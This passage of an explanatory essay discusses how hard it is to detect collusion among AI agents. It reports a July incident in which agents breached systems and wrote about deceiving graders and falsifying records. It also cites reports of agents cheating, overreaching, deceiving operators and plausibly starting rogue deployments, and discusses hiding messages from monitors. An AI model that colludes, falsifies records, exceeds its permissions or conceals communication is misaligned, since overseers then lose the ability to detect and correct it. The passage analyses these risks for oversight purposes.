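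The same problem affects any collection of real incidents, because people can only collect what somebody has noticed. Let *h* be the share of all collusion that agents hide well, *d*ₕ the chance that somebody discovers a hidden case, and *d*ₚ the chance that somebody discovers a plain one. The share of hidden cases among the known ones is then

*h* × *d*ₕ / [*h* × *d*ₕ + (1 − *h*) × *d*ₚ]

Suppose that agents hide half of their collusion, and that people discover 90% of the plain cases and 2% of the hidden ones (these numbers are invented). A discovered case would then have about a 98% chance of being plain, compared with 100% if agents never hid their collusion. Discovering one plain case, such as the July incident, is therefore almost no evidence about how common hidden collusion is.

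The damage also made the attack easier to discover. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later, after a security tool had flagged unusual activity in its systems. Nobody discovered the attack by reading the agents' messages. Agents that coordinated quietly and caused no damage might never have prompted an investigation.

A broader collection of incidents has the same weakness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter Secure AI Now, counts 44 incidents in the report and describes them as agents cheating, overreaching and actively deceiving their operators. That total is a minimum, and it does not measure skilled concealment, because an agent can cheat or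 exceed its permissions openly.

The assessment's main conclusion rests on that count and on the researchers' study of the models' capabilities and the companies' monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This judgement is about what agents could do, so it can allow for behaviour that nobody has caught yet.

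The chains of thought from July can help partly address the selection problem. These agents wrote openly about deceiving graders and falsifying records, so if any of them had planned to hide messages in innocent text, they would probably have written about that too. Searching the transcripts for such plans would take fairly little effort, and finding none would be much stronger evidence of their absence than the current lack of reports. The search would still miss any plan an agent didn't write down.
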